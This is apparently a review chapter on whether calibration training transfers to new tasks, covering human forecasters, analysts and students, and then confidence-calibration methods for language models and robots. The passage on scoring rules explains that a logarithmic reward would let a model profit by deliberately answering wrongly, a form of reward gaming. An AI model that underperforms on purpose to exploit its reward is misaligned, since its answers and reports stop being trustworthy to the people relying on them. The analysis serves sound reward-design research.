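Weather forecasters were better calibrated on some new kinds of forecast than on others. Experiments can test more directly whether training carries over, because researchers choose both the task people practise and the one they are tested on. In 1980, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's training carried over modestly to some tasks and not at all to others, and researchers seldom returned to the question in the years that followed. The later tests differ mainly in how similar the new task is to the trained one. They range from answering new questions about world politics after practising on old ones to recognising words after practising judgments of brightness.

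### New questions about world politics

In 2011 IARPA, a US government agency that funds research for the intelligence services, began a forecasting tournament among five university-based groups. One of them, the Good Judgment Project, recruited volunteers and asked them questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would stop being Italy's prime minister before 2012. Questions stayed open for about 100 days on average, and forecasters could change their probabilities until a question closed.

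*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years of the project, which randomly assigned people to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams. The training took about 45 minutes at the start of the forecasting year. One version, scenario training, taught people to imagine more possible futures. The other, probability training, taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Probability training improved accuracy more.

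The supplement to *Confidence Calibration in a Multi-Year Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, by Moore, Swift and colleagues, includes an exercise from the second year's training on estimating the chance that the Saudi monarchy would survive until the following March. The forecaster starts with the roughly 90% rate at which long-lived autocracies survive a given year, then considers the king's illness. Suppose the king has a 25% chance of dying, and the regime has a 20% chance of collapsing if he dies and 10% if he lives. The overall chance of collapse is then 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.10, or 12.5%, so the forecast for survival is 87.5%.

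The table gives average Brier scores, with and without probability training, for questions that were open for at least a month. Mellers and colleagues use Brier's original formula, so a forecaster who always said 50% on yes/no questions would score 0.50.

| | Year 1, first week | Middle two weeks | Last week | Year 2, first week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
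| Alone, trained | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |

Trained people who worked alone did slightly better at every stage. In teams, the benefit was clear in the first year and inconsistent in the second. All forecasters could see their own Brier scores, so these differences show what training added to that feedback.

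Training improved discrimination more clearly than calibration. In both years, the gain in resolution was very unlikely to be due to chance, while the gain in calibration was close to the usual threshold for significance. Untrained forecasters were more overconfident than trained ones, but both groups were fairly well calibrated. Their worst errors came from not updating early forecasts. When forecasters said 100% in the first fifth of the period a question was open, they were right only about 70% of the time, and many didn't revise those forecasts.

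A method based on past frequencies can still fail badly on a single question. In September 2011 the project asked whether a clash involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the usual rate for such a period, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone.

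Over three years of changing questions, Moore and colleagues found that forecasters' confidence exceeded their accuracy by only about 3 percentage points. As news came in, confidence rose at about the same rate as accuracy. Training reduced overconfidence, which was 1 point among people who had both training and a team. The third year had no untrained teams, so the effect of training on people in teams can't be measured from that year's results.

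The project also offered training at the start of each year, and people could reread it whenever they liked. So although its effects lasted through a season of unfamiliar questions, we don't know how long they would last without a reminder. Forecasters also chose which questions to answer, and trained people answered fewer in the first year. Mellers and colleagues corrected for this in their main comparison of Brier scores by standardising the scores within each question. A calibration curve can't be corrected in the same way because it pools answers to many questions.

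Scoring raises a different doubt, because the usual Brier score ignores the days before a person's first forecast, so people can improve their scores by waiting until the answer is nearly obvious. *Individual foresight* (Schuler, Murmann and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,694 forecasters and 498 questions from all four years of the tournament and proposes a time-weighted version of the score. Day 1 has a weight of 1, day 2 a weight of 2 and so on, and a day without a forecast scores the same as equal probabilities for all the possible answers.

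Suppose a question is open for ten days and the event happens. Anna says 70% every day. Ben waits until day 9, then says 90% on both remaining days. With the simple yes/no form of the Brier score, Anna gets 0.09 and Ben 0.01, so Ben looks better. With time-weighting, Anna still gets 0.09, but Ben gets 0.167 because he made no forecast for the first eight days.

Training and teamwork were each associated with slightly better results under the usual score, but neither had a detectable effect under the time-weighted score. Only putting the best 2% of forecasters in teams together clearly helped, and those people had been selected because they already forecast well. Schuler and colleagues suggest that training and team discussion may delay people's forecasts because they take time.

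Training may still have improved calibration despite this result. The new measure combines accuracy with promptness, so trained people could give better probabilities but lose the advantage by starting late. Mellers and colleagues had also found that training still helped after they allowed for people forecasting later or updating more often. But an intelligence agency needs probabilities early, and by that standard the benefit of 45 minutes' training is unproven.

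### A course for intelligence analysts

The Good Judgment Project's forecasters were overconfident on the whole, so training that only made them less sure would have helped them. To tell whether training teaches people anything more, researchers need a task on which people are not already overconfident. Kelly and Mandel (2024) happened to use such a task in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*.

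They tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after an online course from the company Hubbard Decision Research. One of the analysts' organisations already used the course and wanted to know whether it worked. It takes three to four hours and includes six tests, with 100 true/false statements and 100 interval questions in all. After each test, trainees see the correct answers and how their results compare with the target. They also learn two techniques:

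- In the equivalent bet, a trainee imagines winning $1,000 either if her answer is right or if a wheel stops in her favour, with a chance equal to her stated confidence. If she would rather spin the wheel, her confidence is too high and she should lower it. If she would rather bet on her answer, she should raise it.
- In the premortem, she assumes that her answer is wrong, thinks of reasons why, and adjusts it.

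The course covers general knowledge, but Kelly and Mandel's tests were about the populations of large cities. Analysts judged 20 statements such as "New York-Newark, USA had a larger population than Tokyo, Japan in 2020" and gave their confidence from 50% to 100%. They also gave 90% intervals for the populations of 20 cities. They took one set of tests about a week before the course and another, with new questions of similar difficulty, about two days after it.

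The shares of correct true/false answers in the table are those Kelly and Mandel report. The approximate figures are inferred from their averages and test statistics.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 90% intervals that contained the true population | about 38% | about 74% |
| Correct true/false answers | 80% | 76% |
| Average confidence in true/false answers | about 70% | about 62% |
| Underconfidence on true/false answers | about 10 points | about 14 points |

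The course helped a great deal on the intervals, where the analysts had been severely overconfident. On the true/false statements, they had been underconfident and became more so. This increase was statistically significant, but the accompanying rise in their average calibration error was not.

In Kelly and Mandel's study, analysts became less confident after the course both on interval questions, where they had been overconfident, and on true/false statements, where they had been underconfident. The course would have looked excellent if only the interval questions had been used, and harmful if only the true/false statements had been. An overconfident person improves by becoming less sure, whether she has learned to judge her own knowledge or merely to doubt everything. An underconfident person would become more confident if she had learned to judge her own knowledge, but less confident if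 she had learned general doubt. The analysts' loss of confidence on both tasks is what one would expect if they had learned general doubt. A second task on which they were also overconfident would not have separated the two explanations, however different its subject.

The study had no control group, so some of the change may have come from taking a second test. The second set of true/false statements may also have been slightly harder, since accuracy fell from 80% to 76%. That would justify a small drop in confidence, but confidence fell about twice as much as accuracy did.

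The course probably pushed people in this direction. It covers overconfidence far more than underconfidence, teaches that most people are overconfident at first, and has trainees begin with extremely wide ranges. In the premortem, trainees consider only reasons to doubt an answer.

The hard-easy effect may help explain why the analysts were underconfident on the statements. They got 80% right, compared with about 69% for other people who had judged the same statements in an earlier experiment. Kelly and Mandel also suggest a professional reason. True/false statements resemble analysts' daily forecasts, which an earlier study had also found to be underconfident among Canadian analysts, and vagueness can protect analysts from blame in their work.

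Analysts who improved most on one task did not tend to improve most on the other. The correlation between gains on the two tasks was −0.06 for calibration error and −0.10 for bias, both too small to distinguish from zero. Kelly and Mandel take this as further evidence that the course had not improved an ability to monitor one's own knowledge that both tasks draw on.

That inference is weaker than the one from the opposite biases. With only 20 questions in each test, luck would typically move a person's score by about 10 percentage points, which could hide a real correlation between the gains. The missing correlation also counts as much against one general change in confidence as against better monitoring, because if the course had made some analysts more doubtful than others, the most doubtful should have shown the largest fall in confidence on both tasks. The analysts may have learned two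 separate habits, widening their ranges and moving the confidence slider down.

### From general knowledge to petroleum and football

Companies would like calibration training to work outside the subjects it covers. An oil company, for example, employs engineers and geologists in many specialities, and one general course would cost much less than a course for each. Babadimas and colleagues tested whether training carries over to other subjects with 54 current and recent petroleum students at the University of Adelaide.

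The students first gave 80% intervals for 30 general-knowledge questions, such as how many countries the Nile crosses. The researchers then formed two groups with similar calibration and emailed feedback to one. The feedback included a calibration curve, a plot of each student's intervals against the true answers, and advice to give wider intervals. Both groups then answered 20 more general-knowledge questions and 20 about petroleum engineering, such as how many times stiffer a hard sandstone is than coal.

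Students were asked for 80% intervals on all three tests. Among the 25 who received feedback, the share of intervals containing the true answer rose from 42% to 59% on general knowledge, but it was 50% on the petroleum questions, which differed only in subject. The control group's share was around half on all three tests, so the trained students did no better than the untrained ones on petroleum.

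Babadimas and colleagues could not decide whether any of the training had transferred. On petroleum questions, the trained students did no better than the control group, but they improved by 8 points from their own first test, about half their improvement on general knowledge. The control group had started slightly higher and declined slightly over the three tests, although neither difference was significant. Comparing the two groups' changes suggests some transfer, but the groups were too small to show it reliably.

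The comparison also wasn't fully fair. The researchers counted two students who had received the feedback as controls because they failed a short quiz on it. Of the control group, 72% had previously taken a university course that taught calibration, compared with 40% of the trained group. The course seems to have made little difference, since students who had taken it were no better calibrated than the rest, which suggests that such lessons may not last long.

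The app training in Gruetzemacher and colleagues' football study was also generic, so their students had to apply it to both a new subject and events that had not yet happened. The researchers take the modest improvement in calibration and Brier scores as evidence that generic training can carry over without an expert instructor, but call it only a proof of concept. Martin and Mandel also wanted a method that would work for any subject, but their feedback did not help even on the questions it covered, so there was no improvement to transfer.

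The football result shows less about what people learned than the analysts' results do. The training reduced overconfidence, so the whole improvement could have come from the students becoming less confident in general. Games with an obvious favourite would have been a better test if the students were underconfident about them.

### From trivia to eyewitness memory

In 1999 Brian Bornstein and Douglas Zickafoose tested whether practice on general-knowledge questions would make people's confidence in what they had seen more realistic. People rely on different evidence when they identify a suspect than when they answer such questions. According to Babadimas and colleagues, the training reduced overconfidence in eyewitness memory but did not improve calibration or resolution.

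Overconfidence can fall without a clear improvement in calibration because calibration error is the square of average overconfidence plus a term for how much the errors vary from one confidence level to another. If average overconfidence falls from 8 percentage points to 4 and nothing else changes, calibration error falls by only 0.0048 (0.08² minus 0.04²). Lichtenstein and Fischhoff needed 200 questions a session to measure their trainees' errors to about that precision, and there can hardly be that many questions about one event.

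The lack of any gain in resolution matters more for a court, because jurors want to know which witnesses to believe, and training that makes every witness a little less sure doesn't tell them that.

### From brightness to memory

Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues (2019) gave the longest training, in *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*. Participants completed eight sessions over one to five weeks. On each of the 270 trials in a session, they judged which of two images was brighter and rated their confidence from 1 ("very low") to 4 ("very high"). Before and after the training, they also took a memory test in which they chose which of two words or shapes they had seen earlier.

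Of the 61 people in the analysis, 29 earned points in training for how well their confidence matched their accuracy. The other 32 earned points for judging finer differences in brightness and received no feedback on their confidence. Both groups saw their points after every 27 trials. The computer adjusted the difficulty to keep people right about 75% of the time, so that any change in confidence would not simply reflect easier or harder questions.

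The first group's confidence scores improved and the second group's got worse. The improvement was about as large on the memory test as on the brightness task, although nobody had received feedback on memory. Carpenter and colleagues conclude that training can improve people's general ability to judge their own performance.

Confidence rose here because of the scoring rule, with most of the increase in the first training session. The rule treated ratings of 1 to 4 as a 0%, 33%, 67% and 100% chance of being right. Someone guessing between two images is right half the time, so a rating of 3 would, on average, score at least as well as a rating of 2. Someone who was right 75% of the time would average 0.81 by always choosing 3, but only 0.64 by always choosing 2.

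This change alone could also have improved the memory scores. For the shapes, the computer kept accuracy close to 75% on both the brightness and memory tests, so the level of confidence that earned the most on brightness was also about right for memory. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees had benefited similarly when their follow-up test happened to be as difficult as their training.

Carpenter and colleagues therefore separated the average level of confidence from "metacognitive efficiency", which measures how well people's confidence distinguishes their right answers from their wrong ones, given how good they are at the task. Efficiency also increased in the trained group, but more gradually than confidence. In simulations, raising everyone's confidence improved the calibration score but lowered efficiency, so higher confidence can't easily explain the increase in efficiency. When they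 analysed confidence and efficiency separately, the evidence that either change had transferred to memory was inconclusive.

Even the gain in efficiency is doubtful. The original experiment had not rewarded people for their confidence ratings in the first session, and its instructions about the confidence scale did not match the scoring. In 2022 Martin Rouy and colleagues published a preregistered re-test that corrected both flaws, and they found moderate evidence that the training had no effect. In Haddara and Rahnev's study, a week of feedback likewise did not improve people's ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

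### Recognition failure or a general lowering of confidence

Babadimas and colleagues attribute weak transfer to recognition failure. People who have solved one problem often don't use the same solution on another with the same structure until somebody points out the similarity. A petroleum student who learned to widen her ranges on trivia may not think to do so on questions about sandstone, because engineering feels like a different kind of knowledge. Kelly and Mandel's explanation is that training mainly lowers confidence. On this view, trainees do apply the lesson to new questions, but it helps only if they were overconfident about them.

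The petroleum results fit recognition failure better. The untrained students' 80% intervals contained the answer only about half the time, so students needed to be less confident. If the trained students had widened their petroleum ranges as much as their general ones, they should have done clearly better than the control group. Koriat and colleagues described a similar case in 1980, in which an improvement did not carry over to different subject matter even though the answer format was the same.

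Recognition failure can't explain why the analysts became more underconfident. They had practised both kinds of question, and the course told them to apply its method to every judgment. If they had failed to see the connection, their confidence in the true/false answers would have stayed about the same. Instead it fell, which suggests they applied the lesson where it did harm.

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) supports the view that people learn a general level of confidence, even on the task they practise. In the experiment, 300 novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed cancerous cells. They first practised with the correct answers, then with predictions from an AI system that was right about 94% of the time, and finally took a test alone. One group saw the system's original, underconfident probabilities. Another saw those probabilities adjusted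 to match the system's accuracy, which made most of them close to 0 or 100%. A third saw only whether the system classified each image as cancerous.

Seeing the cautious probabilities reduced people's calibration error from 0.063 to about 0.04, while the error in the other two groups hardly changed. People who saw them gave fewer extreme answers, but did not become better than the others at telling the two kinds of cell apart.

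To check what participants had learned, the researchers also fitted a correction to each person's answers before and after practice. If someone had merely moved every answer towards 50%, the correction would undo the change and the two sets would look alike. If they had learned which cells were hard to judge, their corrected probabilities should be more spread out after practice. The spread increased only slightly, and no more than in the group that saw only verdicts. These results suggest that people learned to give more cautious probabilities, like the system's, but not which cells called for caution. However, the check was exploratory, and the experiment did not test transfer to another task.

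The two explanations therefore concern separate steps, since the learner has to notice that a lesson applies and the lesson has to suit the new question. The petroleum students seem to have failed at the first step and the analysts at the second. Even a crude lesson could produce successful transfer. The witnesses in the 1999 study and the football forecasters were overconfident, so lowering their confidence on every question could have helped them. Carpenter and colleagues' results, if they reflect any transfer at all, suggest that training can also raise confidence on new questions when the scoring rewards it.

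The Good Judgment Project provides the best evidence that people can carry something more useful than a rule to "be less sure" to new questions, because its training also improved discrimination. A forecaster who looks up how often autocracies fall gets a high probability for one country and a low one for another, whereas the rule moves both towards 50%. The project's forecasters could also easily recognise when to use the method, because their training covered the same kind of question as the tournament.

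One experiment could test both explanations. Babadimas and colleagues suggest reminding people to use their training on the new subject, and Kelly and Mandel suggest varying the difficulty of the questions. Researchers could train people on hard trivia, test them on hard and easy questions in their own field, and remind half of them to apply what they had learned. If the main obstacle is that people don't recognize that their training applies, the reminder should change their answers. If they have learned only to be less confident, the reminder should improve their calibration on hard questions but make them more underconfident on easy ones.

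## Training machine confidence on outcomes, 2017 to 2026

Most people who received calibration training seem to have learned a general level of confidence, which helped when it happened to suit the new questions. Machines can learn from far more outcomes than those people saw, because a program can check thousands of answers automatically. Engineers can use these outcomes to fit a correction to the system's probabilities without changing the system, or to train the system itself with a reward that depends on how well its confidence matched the result.

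### Fitting a correction afterwards

In 2017 Chuan Guo and three colleagues described a correction called temperature scaling, which researchers still use as a baseline. A classifier computes a raw score for each possible answer and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by a single number, T, before the conversion. Engineers choose the T that best fits a set of examples with known answers.

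With two possible answers, temperature scaling raises the odds to the power 1/T. If T is 2, a confidence of 95% (odds of 19 to 1) becomes 81%, and 60% becomes 55%. The classifier still picks the same answer, so the correction can't make it more accurate.

Isotonic regression is more flexible. It replaces each level of confidence with the success rate observed around that level, without reversing the order of any answers. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied this method to the open model Qwen3-8B. They asked the model for its chance of answering each of a set of hard factual questions correctly, then compared that number with its success rate over 100 attempts. A correction fitted on training questions reduced the typical gap from 68 percentage points to 16. The same correction made the probabilities of another model, gpt-oss-20b, slightly worse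 on a set of mathematics problems where it was already well calibrated.

### Why the correction fails when conditions change

Suppose a system succeeds in 80% of its attempts, and a reassuring signal, such as a high internal score, appears in 90% of the successes and 30% of the failures. In 1,000 attempts, the signal appears in 720 successes and 60 failures, so a correction fitted to these outcomes assigns a 92% chance of success to attempts with the signal.

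Then the tasks get harder, and only 40% of attempts succeed. If the signal still appears in 90% of successes and 30% of failures, 1,000 attempts will include 360 successes and 180 failures with the signal. An attempt with the signal now has a 67% chance of success, but the fitted correction still gives 92%.

| | Success rate with the signal | Success rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of attempts succeed | 92% | 36% |
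| 40% of attempts succeed | 67% | 9% |

The signal separates successes from failures as well after the change as before. Machine-learning researchers usually measure this separation with the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen success had higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. In this example the AUROC is 0.80 both before and after the change.

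Only calibration gets worse. Researchers in this field usually measure it with the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and success rate. Unlike Murphy's formula, the ECE does not square the gaps. In the example, the ECE rises from 0 to 0.27, an average gap of 27 percentage points.

Changing the temperature T wouldn't correct both figures. Raising it would lower the 92%, but it would also push the 36% up towards 50%, when it should fall to 9%. The right correction divides the odds by six in both cases, because the overall odds of success have fallen from 4:1 to 2:3. To apply it, an engineer must know the new success rate, which requires new outcomes unless the engineer can tell from the tasks that they are harder.

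A shift can also make the signal itself less informative. If the signal began to appear in 60% of failures instead of 30%, its AUROC would fall to 0.65, and no recalibration could restore it.

### Image classifiers and question sets

Real shifts often combine both kinds of damage. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 classifiers on eight tasks and tested them after changes such as a different mammography scanner or a different stain on tissue slides. For classifiers trained from scratch, corrections worked best under shift when the images used to fit them included photographs of textures unrelated to any of the tasks, about one for every ten ordinary images.

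Plain temperature scaling with this addition did at least as well as a method that other researchers had designed for shift. But on several of the eight tasks, the corrections that worked best under shift left the classifiers less well calibrated on familiar images, sometimes by a lot. A likely reason is that with the strange images included, the correction lowers confidence everywhere, which helps in harder conditions but not in the original ones. If so, the classifiers became more cautious in general, as the intelligence analysts did after their course.

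Roschewitz and colleagues also changed the training itself, combining two adjustments that discourage extreme probabilities. Without any later correction, these classifiers had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks, and on two of them it was half that of ordinary training. As with later correction, calibration on familiar images often got worse. Averaging the predictions of several classifiers improved calibration under shift whichever correction the researchers used, although adding the texture photographs then often made it worse.

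The problem in the worked example is clearer in language models. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used four sets of factual questions, fitting a temperature on one set and applying it to another. ECE was 0.089 higher on average than when they fitted and applied the temperature on the same set. They attribute the increase to differences in accuracy between the sets, since the temperature had adapted to how often the model was right on the first one.

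Their alternative, BaseCal, uses the fact that language models tend to be better calibrated before their makers train them to follow instructions. It takes an answer from the finished model and measures the probability that the earlier version assigns to each word or part of a word. A variant that needs less computation estimates those probabilities from the finished model's internal activity. This variant is trained on questions without correct answers, and its average ECE was practically unchanged when it was moved to a new question set.

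Temperature scaling got worse than BaseCal did when moved to a different set, but it still seems to have been better calibrated. By a rough calculation from the results for one Llama model, average ECE on the four sets was 0.38 with no correction, 0.06 with a temperature fitted on the same set, and about 0.15 with one fitted on a different set. BaseCal's lower-compute variant averaged about 0.20 even without a change of set. BaseCal's advantage is that it doesn't need marked answers.

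### Rewarding accurate confidence

The second approach builds on the usual way of training language models to reason. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and the model receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reward does not depend on the model's confidence, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound solution.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), by Mehul Damani and colleagues at MIT, introduced a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model writes a confidence q after its answer, and the reward subtracts a Brier penalty:

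reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer with full confidence scores 1, a wrong answer with full confidence scores −1, and a wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0.

If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states a confidence of q, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². As with the Brier score alone, the expected reward is highest when q equals p. Because p² grows with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.64 at 80% confidence and 0.60 at 100%. An answer with a 50% chance has an expected reward of at most 0.25. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) summarises the original paper's proof as showing that a certain class of proper scoring rules gives the model a reason to be both accurate and calibrated.

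The choice of scoring rule matters because the model controls its answer as well as its confidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the logarithmic score, which is also proper, has no limit on its penalty and so can favor deliberately wrong answers. If it replaces the Brier penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, even with perfectly accurate confidence. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. The model would therefore earn more on average by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. Under the Brier penalty, a deliberately wrong answer never has a higher expected reward than the best honest attempt.

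### From mathematics to science and trivia

None of this guarantees good calibration on problems unlike the training problems. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trained models on 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers, then tested them on GPQA (hard multiple-choice science questions), TriviaQA (general knowledge) and SimpleQA (obscure facts).

In their own method, the model states its confidence twice. Before working on a problem, the model estimates its chance of solving it, and the training target is the share of its attempts that succeed. If six of eight attempts are correct, the target is 75% for all eight. After answering, the model estimates the chance that this particular answer is right, and the target is 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't.

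The table gives ECE followed by AUROC for a model with 7 billion parameters. For CALIBER, it uses the confidence given after the answer.

| | Mathematics | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.208 / 0.644 | 0.419 / 0.584 | 0.276 / 0.763 | 0.720 / 0.592 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 0.211 / 0.502 | 0.609 / 0.503 | 0.317 / 0.674 | 0.789 / 0.627 |
| RLCR | 0.092 / 0.753 | 0.149 / 0.601 | 0.161 / 0.814 | 0.546 / 0.655 |
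| CALIBER | 0.028 / 0.806 | 0.093 / 0.585 | 0.082 / 0.809 | 0.296 / 0.669 |
| Correct answers with CALIBER | 78% | 38% | 63% | 5% |

Calibration improved on every set, including subjects not used in training. The remaining error depended heavily on difficulty. On SimpleQA, where the model was almost always wrong, even CALIBER's confidence was off by 30 points on average.

Discrimination carried over less consistently. It improved after training on TriviaQA, but on GPQA CALIBER's AUROC only went from 0.584 to 0.585, so the whole gain there was in calibration. Its Brier score on GPQA was 0.246, slightly worse than the 0.236 it would have got by giving a confidence of 38% every time.

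A different model with 30 billion parameters did better. Its AUROC on GPQA rose from 0.626 to 0.731, and its Brier score of 0.205 was clearly better than the 0.244 of a constant forecast. The two models have different designs, so size may not be the only reason.

One of the comparison methods made the larger model behave somewhat like forecaster A, giving nearly the same probability every time. This method collected confidence only before the model started work. On mathematics, it reached an ECE of 0.023 and an AUROC of 0.508.

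CALIBER's results on new subjects depended on matching each estimate to its own target. When Finlay and colleagues swapped the two targets, ECE rose on all three new sets for both models, including from 0.025 to 0.143 for the larger model on GPQA. They suggest that an estimate made before any work may reflect signs of difficulty in the question itself, which a fixed correction couldn't use, but they haven't tested this directly.

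### Between mathematics and programming

In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested transfer in both directions with Qwen3-8B and changed how the model expresses confidence. A model trained with RLCR writes its confidence as a number such as "0.9", and in practice it uses only a few numbers. Their method, CREDO, reserves two special symbols for high and low confidence and takes the relative probability of the two as the model's confidence. Training can then adjust that probability towards the outcomes directly rather than through a reward.

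The table shows average ECE over four sets of programming problems and seven sets of mathematics problems.

| | Programming, trained on programming | Programming, trained on mathematics | Mathematics, trained on mathematics | Mathematics, trained on programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers only | 0.182 | 0.315 | 0.199 | 0.335 |
| RLCR | 0.075 | 0.228 | 0.159 | 0.170 |
| CREDO | 0.064 | 0.138 | 0.103 | 0.117 |

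The calibration RLCR learned on programming carried over to mathematics, but ECE tripled in the other direction, from mathematics to programming. Discrimination hardly changed in either direction. On programming problems, AUROC was 0.815 after training on programming and 0.792 after training on mathematics, so the failure was mostly in calibration, as in the worked example.

Differences in difficulty may plausibly explain the lopsided result. The model trained on mathematics solved 82% of new problems from the same source, but only 39% of those from the main programming source. The model trained on programming solved 45% of the programming problems and 70% of the mathematics problems. Its ECE on the easier mathematics problems was 0.034, lower than the 0.054 of the model trained on mathematics.

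Calibration could fail even when the subject stayed the same. The RLCR model trained on mathematics solved 38% of problems from the 2025 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, with an ECE of 0.345. The competition has only 30 problems, but other years' problems gave similar results. Like the model, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees had learned a level of confidence that suited the difficulty of their training questions.

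By contrast, CREDO kept most of its calibration when trained on programming and tested on mathematics. Its ECE was only slightly higher than with training on mathematics. Its discrimination was worse, with an AUROC of 0.855 instead of 0.933, but this was still higher than RLCR's AUROC with training on mathematics.

### A separate judge of the same attempts

Training one model to be both right and calibrated can reduce its accuracy. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-8B solved 54% of mathematics problems after RLCR and 64% after training for correct answers alone. Fan and colleagues found a difference of about 2 points, and Finlay and colleagues found almost none, so the effect evidently depends on the details of the training.

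Ni and colleagues avoid the problem without changing the model's training. Their method, CoCal, trains a small separate network to predict from the model's internal activity whether each answer is right. The network learns from the model's attempts during training, including early failures that become rare later. For comparison, they fitted a correction after training, using an identical network and the same number of attempts from the finished model.

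They trained on mathematics and tested on five sets of factual questions, where the model was right about 31% of the time.

| | ECE, mathematics | ECE, factual questions | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.105 | 0.354 | 0.857 | 0.666 |
| Network fitted afterwards | 0.120 | 0.176 | 0.872 | 0.667 |
| CoCal | 0.103 | 0.104 | 0.896 | 0.726 |

The ECE and AUROC figures come from different versions of the two networks. The version used for AUROC was trained to predict whether each answer was right. The version used for ECE was trained to predict 0 for wrong answers and, for correct answers, the share of attempts at the problem that succeeded.

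That second target favours low confidence. If the model solves a problem in half its attempts, the average target is 25%. Some of CoCal's steady ECE may therefore come from low confidence that happened to suit harder questions, but not all of it can, because the network fitted afterwards had the same target and did worse. CoCal's simpler version also had a low ECE on the three factual sets with detailed results, between 0.04 and 0.13, compared with 0.28 to 0.35 for RLCR.

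Discrimination fell for every method in the table. CoCal kept its calibration on factual questions, but its confidence was a much poorer guide to which answers were wrong.

The network fitted afterwards had half RLCR's ECE on factual questions, so training the model itself is not always the safer choice under distribution shift. The information a correction uses may matter more than when engineers fit it. Temperature scaling uses only the model's raw scores, whereas Ni and colleagues' networks also use traces of how the model processed the question. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) calls for a direct comparison of scoring-rule training and external correction with the same data, model and computing budget.

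### Forecasting uncertain events

The result of a football game is a poor guide to whether a forecast of 70% was right, because the game happens only once, whereas a mathematics problem has a right answer that the program can check repeatedly.

Suppose a team's true chance of winning is 70%, and training compares a forecast of 70% with one of 60%. If the team wins, the 70% forecast has the better Brier score by 0.07. If the team loses, the 60% forecast has the better score by 0.13, since the most pessimistic forecast earns the highest reward after any single defeat. On average, the correct forecast is ahead by only 0.01, and it would take over 300 independent games to distinguish that advantage clearly from chance.

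In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) trained a model to estimate a team's chance of winning during National Football League games. Rewarding the model on the result of each game failed because the results were so noisy and the training corrupted the model's written reasoning. They replaced the result with the share of past teams in a similar position that had gone on to win. If that share was 70%, a forecast of 60% would always score 0.01 worse than a forecast of 70%. They also stopped the reward from altering the reasoning.

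With these changes, a model with 7 billion parameters became as well calibrated as the betting market and better calibrated than a leading model with no special training. However, its Brier score was no better than that of the leading model or a simple table-based estimator. The market had a slightly better Brier score than all three, which Singh and colleagues attribute to live information from the game that the others lacked.

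The change resembles the step from outcome feedback to performance feedback in the human experiments. It relies on a long record of similar situations, which exists for football but not for many political questions. Researchers have also trained models on tens of thousands of questions drawn from the news, rewarding them based on Brier scores. According to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, one such model's calibration has been tested on unfamiliar questions, but nobody has yet tried the model in expert tournaments or with real money at stake.

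The choice of scoring rule also affects which errors training corrects first. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares five proper rules as rewards and notes that they are sensitive to different parts of the probability scale. If an event happens after a forecast of 0.1% instead of 1%, the Brier penalty rises only from 0.98 to 1.00, while the logarithmic penalty rises from 4.6 to 6.9. A logarithmic reward is therefore much more sensitive to errors in forecasts of rare events. It is unsuitable for RLCR because a model can exploit it by answering wrong on purpose, but a model can't do this when it only forecasts a fixed event.

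## Robots that predict their own success, 2023 to 2026

A robot that tries to put a wine glass on a shelf can break it, whereas a program can check a language model's answer to a mathematics problem without damaging anything. It therefore helps to know the robot's chances early. A robot's self-assessment is its estimate of the probability that an attempt will succeed, which it gives before moving or updates during the attempt. An operator could take over when that probability is low.

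Most of this research concerns vision-language-action models (VLAs), networks that take camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate" and produce the robot's next movements. Developers usually start with a network trained on images and text, then train it to imitate recordings of successful robot movements. According to *SAFE* (2025), by Gu and colleagues, these models succeed in up to 80 to 90% of attempts at tasks they were trained on, but only 30 to 60% of attempts at new ones.

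### Why imitation doesn't teach a robot its chances

Imitation training rewards a model for predicting the demonstrator's next movement, so the model isn't trained to estimate whether an attempt will succeed. Nearly all the recordings end in success, which also leaves the model few failures to learn from.

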